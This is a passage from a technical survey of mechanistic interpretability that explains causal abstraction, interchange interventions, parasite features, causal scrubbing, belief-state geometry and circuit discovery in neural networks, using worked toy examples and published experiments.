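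An unrestricted map can match this network to the causal model. We give each input a serial number and write that number into both coordinates, so the activations (3, 4) become (34, 34) and (8, 1) become (81, 81). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up $V$, or any other variable, from the first coordinate alone. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (81, 34). No input produces unequal coordinates, so we can choose which activations this pair stands for. We choose (6.1, 0), which the network adds and rounds to 6, as the causal model predicts. There are 9,900 such mixed pairs, and we can give each one its own unused activations with a sum that rounds to the predicted output. Every swap then succeeds, and ordinary runs stay the same.

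The general proof does this for infinitely many inputs. It never runs out of unused settings, because activations vary continuously. If a setting clearly produces some output, a small enough change to it doesn't change the output. Each output therefore has uncountably many settings, while the inputs and swaps use only countably many.

In the toy example, the distinction between odd and even exists only in our table of 9,900 pairs, and the network just adds up what the table supplies. A fair comparison of lengths must count the table as part of the explanation, which makes the explanation much longer than a plain list of the network's 100 answers.

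The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations to different inputs, if we ignore rounding. Some models may be unable to give certain tokens the highest probability, whatever their activations, but this seems rare.

Smaller networks can violate the assumption that no information is lost. In the hand-built equality network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0 whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). A rival causal model has the identity of the first object as its only intermediate variable. If the second object in the base is 1, swapping in the variable's value from (0, 0) should make the first pair differ, and swapping it in from (1, 1) should make the pair match. No alignment map for that layer can produce both results, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same activations. So when a network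 discards information, it can't be matched to some causal models, however flexible the map is.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it from a limited number of examples. The researchers therefore trained three kinds of map and tested them on new swaps. One kind picked groups of neurons, another was linear, as in DAS, and the most powerful kind was a reversible neural network with up to ten layers.

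On hierarchical equality, linear maps gave the familiar result that the variables for matching pairs are much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With reversible networks as the maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the variables' apparent location depended on the choice of map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point about the definitions, noting that an exact transformation guarantees that interventions match but doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. The most powerful maps also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

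The model based on the first object's identity stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested the identity is present in the activations, but in a form none of these maps could use. This weakens the earlier evidence that trained equality networks discard the objects, since the rotations in that experiment might also have been too simple to isolate them.

A more telling experiment used networks that researchers had trained to follow a chosen method. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One causal model checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. A rival model checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair does, and answers yes if both checks succeed. The researchers trained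 one network to hold the first model's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the rival's. With linear maps, the right causal model got a perfect score at that layer, while the wrong one got about 0.75 on one network and 0.65 on the other. With reversible networks as maps, the difference almost disappeared.

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. After "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", a model should predict "Anna". The proposed causal model has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABBA, as here, or ABAB. It outputs the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. The researchers tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learn the task. Yet reversible networks perfectly aligned the causal model with untrained versions of all four. They also aligned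 it with the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task, though less accurately than before training. The paper suggests that late in training the activations of these small models become too similar for a map to extract the necessary information.

The theorem doesn't cover models that fail at the task. But every test run in this experiment included a swap, so the map itself could have supplied the right answer each time.

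The researchers had trained and tested the maps on different sentences, but the same names appeared in both sets. When they tested the 410M model with names that were not in the map's training data, they found no working alignment for the untrained version. For the trained version, the reversible network still reached perfect IIA, and a linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model seems to have relied on particular names. This is only one model at one layer, but testing with new names is an easy safeguard, and Mueller and colleagues already use new names in the private test set of their benchmark.

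The complexity of the map needed for high IIA also changes during training. The 410M model starts to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible network used as the map reached near-perfect IIA at every stage, including the start, so its score doesn't show when the model learned the task. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

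This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, although the paper acknowledges that it has no formal argument for this intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. They can also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in onion-like layers, where a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the position. No rotation separates these variables. As of 2025, they knew of no such causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

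Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore overlook variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, the test becomes trivial. Research on probes never resolved a similar trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Failed searches are also hard to interpret. One of five copies of the 410M model, trained with different random seeds, solved the task, but the researchers failed to align it even with a powerful map. They attribute the failure to how they trained the map, because their theorem implies that a perfect one should exist.

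### Parasite features

Linear maps can also make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, trace this to pairs of directions in activation space. A discriminative direction separates two kinds of input. Moving the activations along a steering direction changes the output predictably. A parasite feature is a spurious variable that an alignment map creates by joining one direction of each kind, although the network does not connect them.

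Their main example is an absurd grammar rule that makes the verb singular when the subject is a man and plural when the subject is a woman, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Suppose we add one neuron to such a model, with a value of −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

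We can write the relevant activations as $(g, n)$, where $g$ is the new neuron and $n$ is the position along a direction that controls the verb. The model outputs "are" if $n$ is positive and "is" if $n$ is negative. Suppose "the man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5). We swap along the diagonal halfway between the two axes, using the last section's formula for a single direction with $\mathbf{a} = (0.707, 0.707)$. With the man as the base and the woman as the source, the swap adds 1 to both coordinates, giving (0, 0.5), so the model outputs "are". A swap between two men changes nothing. The subject's gender therefore seems to control the verb, even though the gender neuron has no effect on anything.

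A rotation at this angle passes on only half of the gap in $g$. If $n$ had started at −1.5, the swap would have raised it only to −0.5, and the verb would have stayed singular. A general linear map can read along one direction $\mathbf{r}$ and write along another direction $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_b + \big(\mathbf{r} \cdot (\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b)\big)\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{w} = 1.$$

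With $\mathbf{r} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{w} = (1, 2)$, the same swap raises $n$ by 4, from −1.5 to 2.5. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two kinds of input form tight enough clusters along the discriminative direction. The required tightness depends on the distance between the clusters and on how far the activations must move to change the output. A rotation also works if the clusters are far enough apart.

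Real models have many directions that separate one kind of input from another, even though they have no idle gender neuron. Sutter and colleagues found the absurd rule in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. Standard DAS, which uses plain rotations, worked about as well in GPT-2 Medium. At the best layer, it raised the odds of the verb form that the rule predicts more than twelvefold.

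Nobody would seriously propose this rule, and one ordinary run refutes it, because the model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". The carried 1 in two-digit addition is a more serious case, because a method that uses it gives the right answers. Rotations did not reliably swap the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible maps did.

Success in changing the answer by 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses a carry, because Sutter and colleagues could also train maps that used the carry to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6% each time. A swap could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 88 about as easily as to 81, the answer without the carry, though no sensible method of addition has a variable that would change it to 88.

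They then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The dimensions are enough to control the answer, but Llama hardly needs them to add. (Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small drop isn't conclusive.)

The layout of the two dimensions supports the same conclusion. Sums with and without a carry separate along one diagonal, while the answer changes along the perpendicular diagonal. When the researchers trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

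The diagnosis is less certain for the carry than for the rule about gender. A parasite feature joins two causally independent directions, and Sutter and colleagues admit that independence is hard to define inside a network. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English, but a carry should add ten, so the case against the carry rests on the other amounts, the removal test and the geometry. Llama might also store a genuine carry variable non-linearly, which these maps would miss.

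Makelov and colleagues described a similar problem in 2024, which they called an interpretability illusion. As Sutter and colleagues explain it, the illusion involves a discriminative direction, which lies in a part of the activations that has no effect on the output, and a steering direction, which is dormant on ordinary inputs. A swap along a direction between the two activates the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues considered such swaps unfaithful because they rely on activations that the rest of the network doesn't use.

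Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DAS, replied that a faithful variable can have the same property. Suppose one layer writes a variable into two units, and the next layer reads only one of them. Copying both units is a reasonable way to swap the variable, even though one of them has no effect. So the use of ignored activations isn't enough to show that a match is spurious. This reply only partly answers the objection to parasite features, which is that the network doesn't use their discriminative direction to set their steering direction. That can be true even if the discriminative direction has real uses elsewhere in the network and the steering direction is active on ordinary inputs.

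### Two inputs that are always equal

A match can mislead even without a learned map. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a network with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A middle unit, $X_3$, copies $X_1$, and the output, $X_5$, copies $X_3$, so $X_2$ never affects the output. We run the network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two inputs are always equal.

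The high-level model is a chain, $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$, in which each variable copies the one before. We match $Y_2$ to $X_3$ and $Y_3$ to the output, but we match $Y_1$ to $X_2$, the input that has no effect. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), all the values agree, even when we intervene on the middle variable. For example, forcing $X_3$ to 1 on the input (0, 0) makes the output 1, and forcing $Y_2$ to 1 makes $Y_3$ equal to 1. The high-level model passes every one of these tests even though $Y_1$ is matched to the wrong input. On (1, 0), it predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

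Changing $X_2$ without changing $X_1$ would expose the mistake, but that would mean running the network on (0, 1) or (1, 0), which the example excludes. The post suggests that readers who would rather not treat the inputs as separately adjustable can regard them as a single variable with two possible values.

Perfectly correlated inputs also occur in practice. In the question-forming experiments of McCoy and colleagues, the first auxiliary was also the main auxiliary in every question in the training data. On swaps between such sentences, a causal model with a variable for the main auxiliary would predict the same results as one with a variable for the first auxiliary, so the swaps couldn't show which auxiliary a network followed.

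One commenter objected that every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs, because for any network and range of inputs we can imagine another network that behaves identically on that range and differently outside it. An explanation that fits the range therefore can't guarantee what happens beyond it. The post's author agreed, but said the puzzle was meant to show that the chain misdescribes how the network works even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that the error on (1, 0) only reveals this.

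Another suggestion was to attach the condition $X_1 = X_2$ to the chain, since explanations that hold only on a narrow range are still useful. The author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one. This seems right if we want to know about mechanisms, because someone repairing the network would still look for the fault at the wrong input. For prediction, the condition is an improvement because we then know not to rely on the chain for (1, 0), although it doesn't show what the network will do there.

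### Control and new inputs

Geiger and colleagues answer the triviality theorem in their paper on computational explanation, and their answer also bears on parasite features and the equal-inputs puzzle. They first place the theorem in the older debate about what it takes to implement an algorithm. In that debate, the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), among others, objected that simple mappings are too easy to find. Chalmers's stricter condition was meant to answer them, but the new theorem is a stronger argument of the same kind because its contrived maps also pass the causal test.

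Geiger and colleagues then point out that a contrived map still gives us control, because it specifies how to change the network so that its output responds as if we had set one variable of the algorithm and left the others alone. On James Woodward's well-known philosophical account, a causal explanation is good because it lets us answer such "what if" questions and manipulate a system. Geiger and colleagues also compare the theorem with proofs, usually presented as good news, that any agent that behaves well enough must contain a certain internal structure.

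However, the control can be fairly trivial. To build the table for the toy network, we had to work out the causal model's answer to each of the 9,900 swaps in advance, so we could have got the same effect by writing those answers directly over the output. Geiger and colleagues also accept that some maps may be too complicated to compute or use, which would make them less attractive as explanations.

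Their main answer is that we usually want more than control. They think a contrived map would give us about all we could ask for if we cared about only one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But we see only a small sample of what a network does, and tasks like summarising a text have no precise boundary. A good explanation should therefore help us predict what the network will do in new circumstances. It can do so only if new inputs lead to the right values of the same internal variables, as when arrows replace faces in the equality task. We have little reason to expect this from a map that is unrelated to how the network works.

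For example, given the new input (10, 4), the toy network stores both numbers and correctly outputs 14. Our table has no entry for this input, so we can't use the alignment to predict what a swap involving it would do. If we instead describe the network as storing two numbers and adding them, the simple map that copies a hidden unit works for 10 as it did for the digits.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that this might justify a preference for linear maps. They also think predicting behaviour on new inputs requires some understanding of how the network learns, which an alignment alone doesn't provide.

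### Is the reply circular?

The reply is a problem if we want to use causal abstraction to explain generalisation. Suppose we say that a network compares new objects correctly because it implements the equality graph. If we then say that this match is better than a contrived one because it carries over to new objects, we seem to have explained the network's success on new objects by citing that success.

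Whether this is circular depends partly on when researchers use the new inputs. If they choose between maps by looking at what the network does on those inputs, they can't claim that the map predicted it. If they fix the map and the causal model first, the prediction isn't circular, because it can fail on the new inputs, as it did on the new names for the untrained Pythia model. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on Alpaca when they kept a rotation fixed and changed the prices.

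But the order of events doesn't explain why we should have expected success. Perfect IIA on the original inputs doesn't explain it either, because contrived maps achieve that too, so the reason has to come from some other property of the map. Geiger and colleagues describe variables as "native" to the network but don't define the term, and if it only means that the variables carry over to new inputs, the explanation is circular again. Linearity and size are better candidates, because we can check them without any new inputs. Whether maps with these properties carry over more often is an empirical question, and there is some evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

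Even a map that generalises to new inputs can be misleading. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map that made the topic control the answer, with entertainment leading to "positive" and food to "negative". On nouns and adjectives not used to train the map, a swap between topics made the target answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. The map works on new words because Llama has a general way of telling food from entertainment. It is still misleading because Llama should be judging the sentiment from the adjectives.

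Testing on new inputs can therefore detect a map that has memorised its examples, but it may not detect one that joins two general and unrelated directions. In the sentiment case, ordinary outputs are enough to refute the causal model, which implies that Llama should call even a wonderful meal negative. Ordinary outputs can't refute the carry this way, because a method with a carry gives the right sums.

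The two accounts of the carry make different predictions about mistakes. Researchers could give Llama harder or unusually worded sums and look for cases where the supposed carry variable has the wrong value. If Llama uses that variable, its answers in those cases should tend to be wrong by exactly ten. If the variable is a parasite, a wrong value should not affect the answer.

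## What other frameworks of abstraction are there?

Interchange interventions are one way to test a proposed causal model. Researchers could instead make only the swaps that should have no effect, or check each step of the model separately. They could also work out the high-level model from the training data before looking inside the network. The choice of method affects which wrong explanations researchers can rule out. It is less clear whether any of these alternatives reveals more about how the network behaves on new inputs.

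### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, relies on swapping activations in ways that should not change a network's behaviour. The researchers begin with a behaviour, usually low loss on a dataset (loss measures how wrong the outputs are). They propose a small graph of variables and specify which part of the network matches each one. If two inputs give a variable the same value, the matching activations from those inputs should be interchangeable. Activations that match nothing in the graph should be replaceable with activations from any input.

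In the hand-built equality network, the input (1, 0, 1, 1) gives $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 1$. We can take $h_1$ and $h_2$ from another input whose first two values also differ from each other, such as (0, 1, 0, 1), and $h_3$ and $h_4$ from one whose last two values match, such as (0, 0, 0, 0). The output is still 0.01, as the graph implies. The full algorithm works backwards from the output, draws new inputs at every step and makes all the permitted replacements in a single run. The hypothesis passes if the average loss over many runs stays the same.

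These swaps can expose a wrong mechanism even though they never change a high-level variable. The faulty graph for computing the larger of two numbers had only one variable, indicating which number is larger. That variable has the same value for (3, 5) and (1, 8), so we may copy $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ from the run on (1, 8) into the run on (3, 5). The network then outputs (0 + 7 + 8)/2 = 7.5 instead of 5, so the graph fails.

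Redwood's researchers tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the right answers are shuffled. One hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and close parentheses, and the third checks the nesting. The score was 88% when the researchers added a claim about how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they instead added a claim about the third head, and 72% when they added both.

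They also studied induction, in which a language model that has seen "AB" predicts "B" after the next "A". The standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the model's performance. This rose to 86% when they let information flow along more paths, for example by letting the model compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that negative results like these were the work's main contribution and helped persuade the team to give up interpretability. He thinks explanations do badly under scrubbing because they really are unimpressive. But another researcher used scrubbing to check published explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic, and found that they held up quite well.

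A hypothesis can also score highly because it is not specific. Suppose a graph has a variable for every part of the network, and each variable stores everything it receives. No two different inputs count as equivalent, so the method allows no swaps and the score is 100%. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, which is why the parentheses scores fell as the researchers added detail.

Scrubbing also never compares the graph's answers with the network's. If we changed the equality graph to answer "no" wherever it now answers "yes", the permitted swaps and the score would stay the same. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the method as a test of what information is present at each part of a model and how the model combines it. Predicting outputs also requires the right function at each step. Geiger and colleagues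 express scrubbing, among other methods, in terms of causal abstraction, but scrubbing and the causal abstraction test can disagree.

### Checking one step at a time

A locally consistent abstraction has to get each step right separately. For a high-level variable $X$, let $f_X$ be its function in the graph and $g_X$ the function that computes the matching activations in the network. If $\mathbf{a}$ stands for the activations that feed into that step, the condition is

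$$\tau\big(g_X(\mathbf{a})\big) = f_X\big(\tau(\mathbf{a})\big).$$

As with exact transformation, translating before or after the computation must give the same result, but here the comparison covers only one step. The translation $\tau$ may be learned, but it must leave the final output unchanged. Otherwise, $\tau$ could map every output to the same value, and a useless graph would pass.

A small network shows how this can disagree with the other tests. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

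$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad w = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3), \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{2}(u + w).$$

Both units are 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The proposed graph has a variable $U$, which is 1 if both inputs are 1, and an output that copies $U$. We match $U$ to $u$ and leave $w$ out.

The graph passes the local test on ordinary runs. The unit $u$ always has the value of $U$, and the output always equals $u$, because $w$ equals $u$ on every input.

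The graph fails the other two tests. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, swapping $u$ gives an output of 0.5, but the graph predicts 0. Over all sixteen pairs, the IIA is 62.5%. Scrubbing replaces $w$ with its value on a random input, because the graph treats $w$ as irrelevant. This raises the average loss (squared error) from 0 to 3/32. Shuffling the right answers would give a loss of 3/8, so the graph recovers 75% of the performance although it leaves out half of the mechanism. If we had used scrubbing to explain the average output instead of the loss, the errors would have cancelled and the graph would have passed.

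The local test can also catch mistakes that the others miss. Suppose a network's only hidden unit copies $x_1$, but its outgoing weight is zero, so the output is always 0. Someone might propose a graph in which this unit computes whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ and the output ignores the result. No swap can refute this graph, because the output never changes. But the unit has the same value on (1, 0) and (1, 1), so no translation can recover from it whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

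| Proposed explanation | Swaps, with outputs compared | Causal scrubbing | Local test on ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of two duplicate units matters | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| An idle unit computes something it doesn't | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Every variable stores everything it receives | Fails | Passes | Fails |

On ordinary runs, the local test is weaker than it looks from the formula. A graph that gives the right outputs passes as long as some function can compute each variable from the matching activations, so the test is no stronger than training one probe per variable. We can make the test stricter by taking the activations that feed into a step from different inputs. In the small network, $u$ and $w$ would then sometimes differ, and the graph would fail.

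Errors don't build up from step to step in a local test, which can be an advantage or a drawback. Suppose that a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the graph does the same with 32-bit numbers. Each step of the graph is almost exactly right, but a double pendulum is chaotic, so the small errors grow until the final predictions are useless. The graph would score highly on the local test as a description of the mechanism, but it would fail a test that compares final outputs. Local tests also need less computation. The amount grows in proportion to the size of the graph and the network, while for scrubbing it can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Testing the full hypothesis about parentheses meant combining activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

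### Compositional abstraction

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate these ideas in category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine. A model in their framework comes with a set of queries, which are the questions that we can put to it. One query might be what the output is for each input when we force $B_1$ to a chosen value. If $Q_L$ is a query about the network and $Q_H$ is the matching query about the graph, the basic rule is

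$$\tau_{\text{out}} \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau_{\text{in}},$$

where $\circ$ means that the process on the right happens first. Mathematicians call a family of translations that obeys this rule for every query a natural transformation. By changing the set of queries, Lorenz and Tull recover exact transformation, constructive abstraction, interchange interventions and the distributed interventions behind DAS. Their definition also covers models that aren't causal, including quantum circuits.

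Lorenz and Tull distinguish two directions of matching. A downward abstraction starts with a question about the graph and finds the corresponding question about the network. An upward abstraction starts with a particular change to the network and finds its high-level counterpart, if it has one. Researchers usually present causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is often more fundamental.

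Most of this changes nothing for someone with a network and a proposed graph. The IIA would be the same, and the right activations would be just as hard to find. The exception is a stricter condition that Lorenz and Tull call mechanism-level abstraction, which requires the rule to hold for each mechanism as well as for the queries. The graph with the idle unit satisfies the rule if we ask only about the final output, but it fails at the mechanism level. This condition is similar to the local test, but a mechanism-level abstraction must also give the right answers under intervention. Lorenz and Tull prove which groupings of variables allow it, but leave open how often real examples meet the condition.

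### Belief states

All the methods so far need someone to propose a graph. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of research on chaotic systems, offers a way to derive one. Suppose a process with hidden states produced the data. An ideal observer who knows the process but can't see its state has to keep track of how likely each state is. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

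Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Its hidden states are $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, named after what comes next. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then the belief after seeing the token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

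The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of producing $x$ and moving from each state to each other state, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Starting with all three states equally likely, we get:

| Tokens seen | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
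| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After "10" and after "01", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network could predict it correctly without distinguishing the two cases. But it will need the distinction one token later, so computational mechanics predicts that a well-trained network keeps different internal states for them. Many hidden processes can produce the same data, but the data determine which pasts lead to the same predictions for the whole future. Grouping those pasts together defines the high-level variable and its values, so researchers don't have to guess how a person would do the task.

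Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on data from such processes. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They used linear regression to look for the beliefs in the network's 64-dimensional final activations, and found a plane in which the activations closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

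Another process produces two random bits followed by a third that depends on both. Its 36 belief states often give the same next-token prediction. The researchers could recover these states from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network had kept information useful only for later predictions.

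These experiments used probes, so they didn't show that the networks used the beliefs. The theory also doesn't require a network to store beliefs linearly, and somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves the second task without storing them linearly.

The belief formula looks like a causal model in which each belief depends on the previous belief and the new token. A transformer can't easily compute beliefs that way, because it processes all the positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention starts from the belief before any tokens are seen and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. In the process with the random digit, this sum would assign 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 to $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$ after "10". The right beliefs are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so later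 computation has to fix the result. The researchers saw this in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, where the activations formed a different fractal after attention and the right one at the end.

They also predicted the attention pattern from the data process. For one setting of Mess3, a token's attention weight should be multiplied by 0.55 for each step further back in the text, and the trained network's attention weights closely matched this. But if we changed a finished belief at one position in a one-layer transformer, the beliefs at later positions would stay the same, because attention reads the tokens rather than the earlier beliefs. So the theory can give the right values for a variable even when its step-by-step update is the wrong causal graph for the network.

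The data don't fully determine the representation either. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes into one stream of tokens. A network could track all the joint possibilities, which would take 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which would take 10. Both give equally good predictions if the processes are independent given the tokens. The trained networks used about 10 dimensions. Even when the processes were not conditionally independent, the networks kept them separate early in training, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate. To predict the representation, we therefore need to know something about which representations networks tend to learn, as well as the data. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this line of work to interacting agents.

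Large language models seem to form belief states too. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in a model's activations with a different one, the model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

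This is better evidence than a probe alone, but a belief includes a prediction for the next token, and that prediction might account for the whole change in the output. Balcells and colleagues could change the rest of the belief and detect the change in later layers, but they don't know whether it affects predictions of tokens further ahead.

The bigger obstacle for ordinary language is that nobody knows the process that produced it, so nobody can calculate the right beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by hiding an eight-state process in natural-looking text. The trained model's beliefs about that process were a noisier version of the ideal observer's. This shows that the method can work on realistic text if researchers plant the hidden variable themselves.

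### Inputs outside the tested set

None of these frameworks limits what a network may do on untested inputs, unless someone proves that the explanation holds there too. Suppose we repair the graph for the two duplicate units by adding a second variable, $W$, and averaging $U$ and $W$, with both variables computed by the formula for $u$. When the inputs are zeros and ones, the repaired graph passes every swap, scrubbing and the local test. But on (0.75, 0.75) it predicts 0.5, while the network outputs 0.25, because in the network $u$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 0. The stricter tests were useful because they revealed the second unit, but they couldn't show what it does on untested inputs.

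Redwood's method makes this dependence explicit, because the dataset is part of what the researchers set out to explain. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Category theory doesn't remove this limit either. If a variable can be 0 or 1, Lorenz and Tull's equations cover only those two values, and allowing it to be 0.75 adds new equations to check. We could prove the equations for all real numbers, as we could for the exact model of the equality network, but we would have to derive the proof from the weights.

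An explanation that stops working on a new input can still serve as a warning. If it holds on normal inputs, researchers can run the network on an unusual one and check whether the same mechanism produced the answer. An explanation that covers too much could be a drawback here, because it might include the mechanism they want to detect. The check also needs the network's activations on the new input, so it can't predict them.

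Computational mechanics is also limited, because it doesn't define the observer's belief after a sequence that the process can't produce. The process with the random digit, for example, can never produce "000". After "00", the observer is certain that the next token is 1, so if a 0 follows, the formula for the new belief divides zero by zero. A trained network would still produce some output, but the theory doesn't predict what it would be.

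Computational mechanics may make no prediction even for inputs that the process does produce, if training left them out. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three tokens, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. The groups came from three contexts, each with its own symbols. In one context, training never required a network to predict the cause after seeing both effects. If each effect matches its cause 80% of the time, an ideal observer who knew the process would give the matching cause odds of 4 to 1 after one effect and 16 to 1 after two matching effects. But a network could be perfect on its training task without computing these odds in the held-out context, so computational mechanics makes no prediction there, as Mohammadpour and Franke note.

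They added the hypothesis that tokens with the same role have similar representations in every context, and that the networks add up evidence by a shared mechanism. If so, what the networks learn in two contexts should carry over to the third, and it largely did. The error on the held-out cases was about ten times the overall error, but far below that of a random baseline. The representations of causes and effects had a similar layout in each context, and changing the networks' internal beliefs shifted their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

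## How does a high-level model connect to circuits?

Most of the methods described so far start with proposed variables and look for activations that match them. Circuit researchers instead find the parts of the network that matter for a task and then try to work out what those parts compute. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these strategies "what-then-where" and "where-then-what". A full explanation must include both the variables and their place in the network, so the two strategies ought to converge.

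### Finding a circuit

Researchers looking for a circuit in a transformer treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, the layers of ordinary units that alternate with attention. Each component reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. An edge means that a later component reads what an earlier one added. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 edges in the language model Pythia-410M.

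Activation patching measures how much one part of the graph matters. It takes three runs:

1. The clean run uses a normal prompt, and the researchers save every activation.
2. The corrupted run uses a changed prompt that lacks the information needed for the task.
3. The patched run repeats one of these with a single activation copied from the other.

Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. If copying one head's corrupted activation into the clean run makes "Mary" less likely, the answer depended on that head. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Both are interchange interventions, but no causal model predicts the new output, so any large change counts as evidence that the head matters.

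ACDC, an automated method from 2023, uses patching to prune the graph. It goes through the edges and replaces what each one carries with its corrupted value. If $C$ is the set of edges still in the graph, $x$ the clean prompt and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one, ACDC removes edge $e$ for good when

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ p_{C \setminus \{e\}}(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) < \tau.$$

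The KL divergence on the left measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the full network's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit that matches the network less closely.

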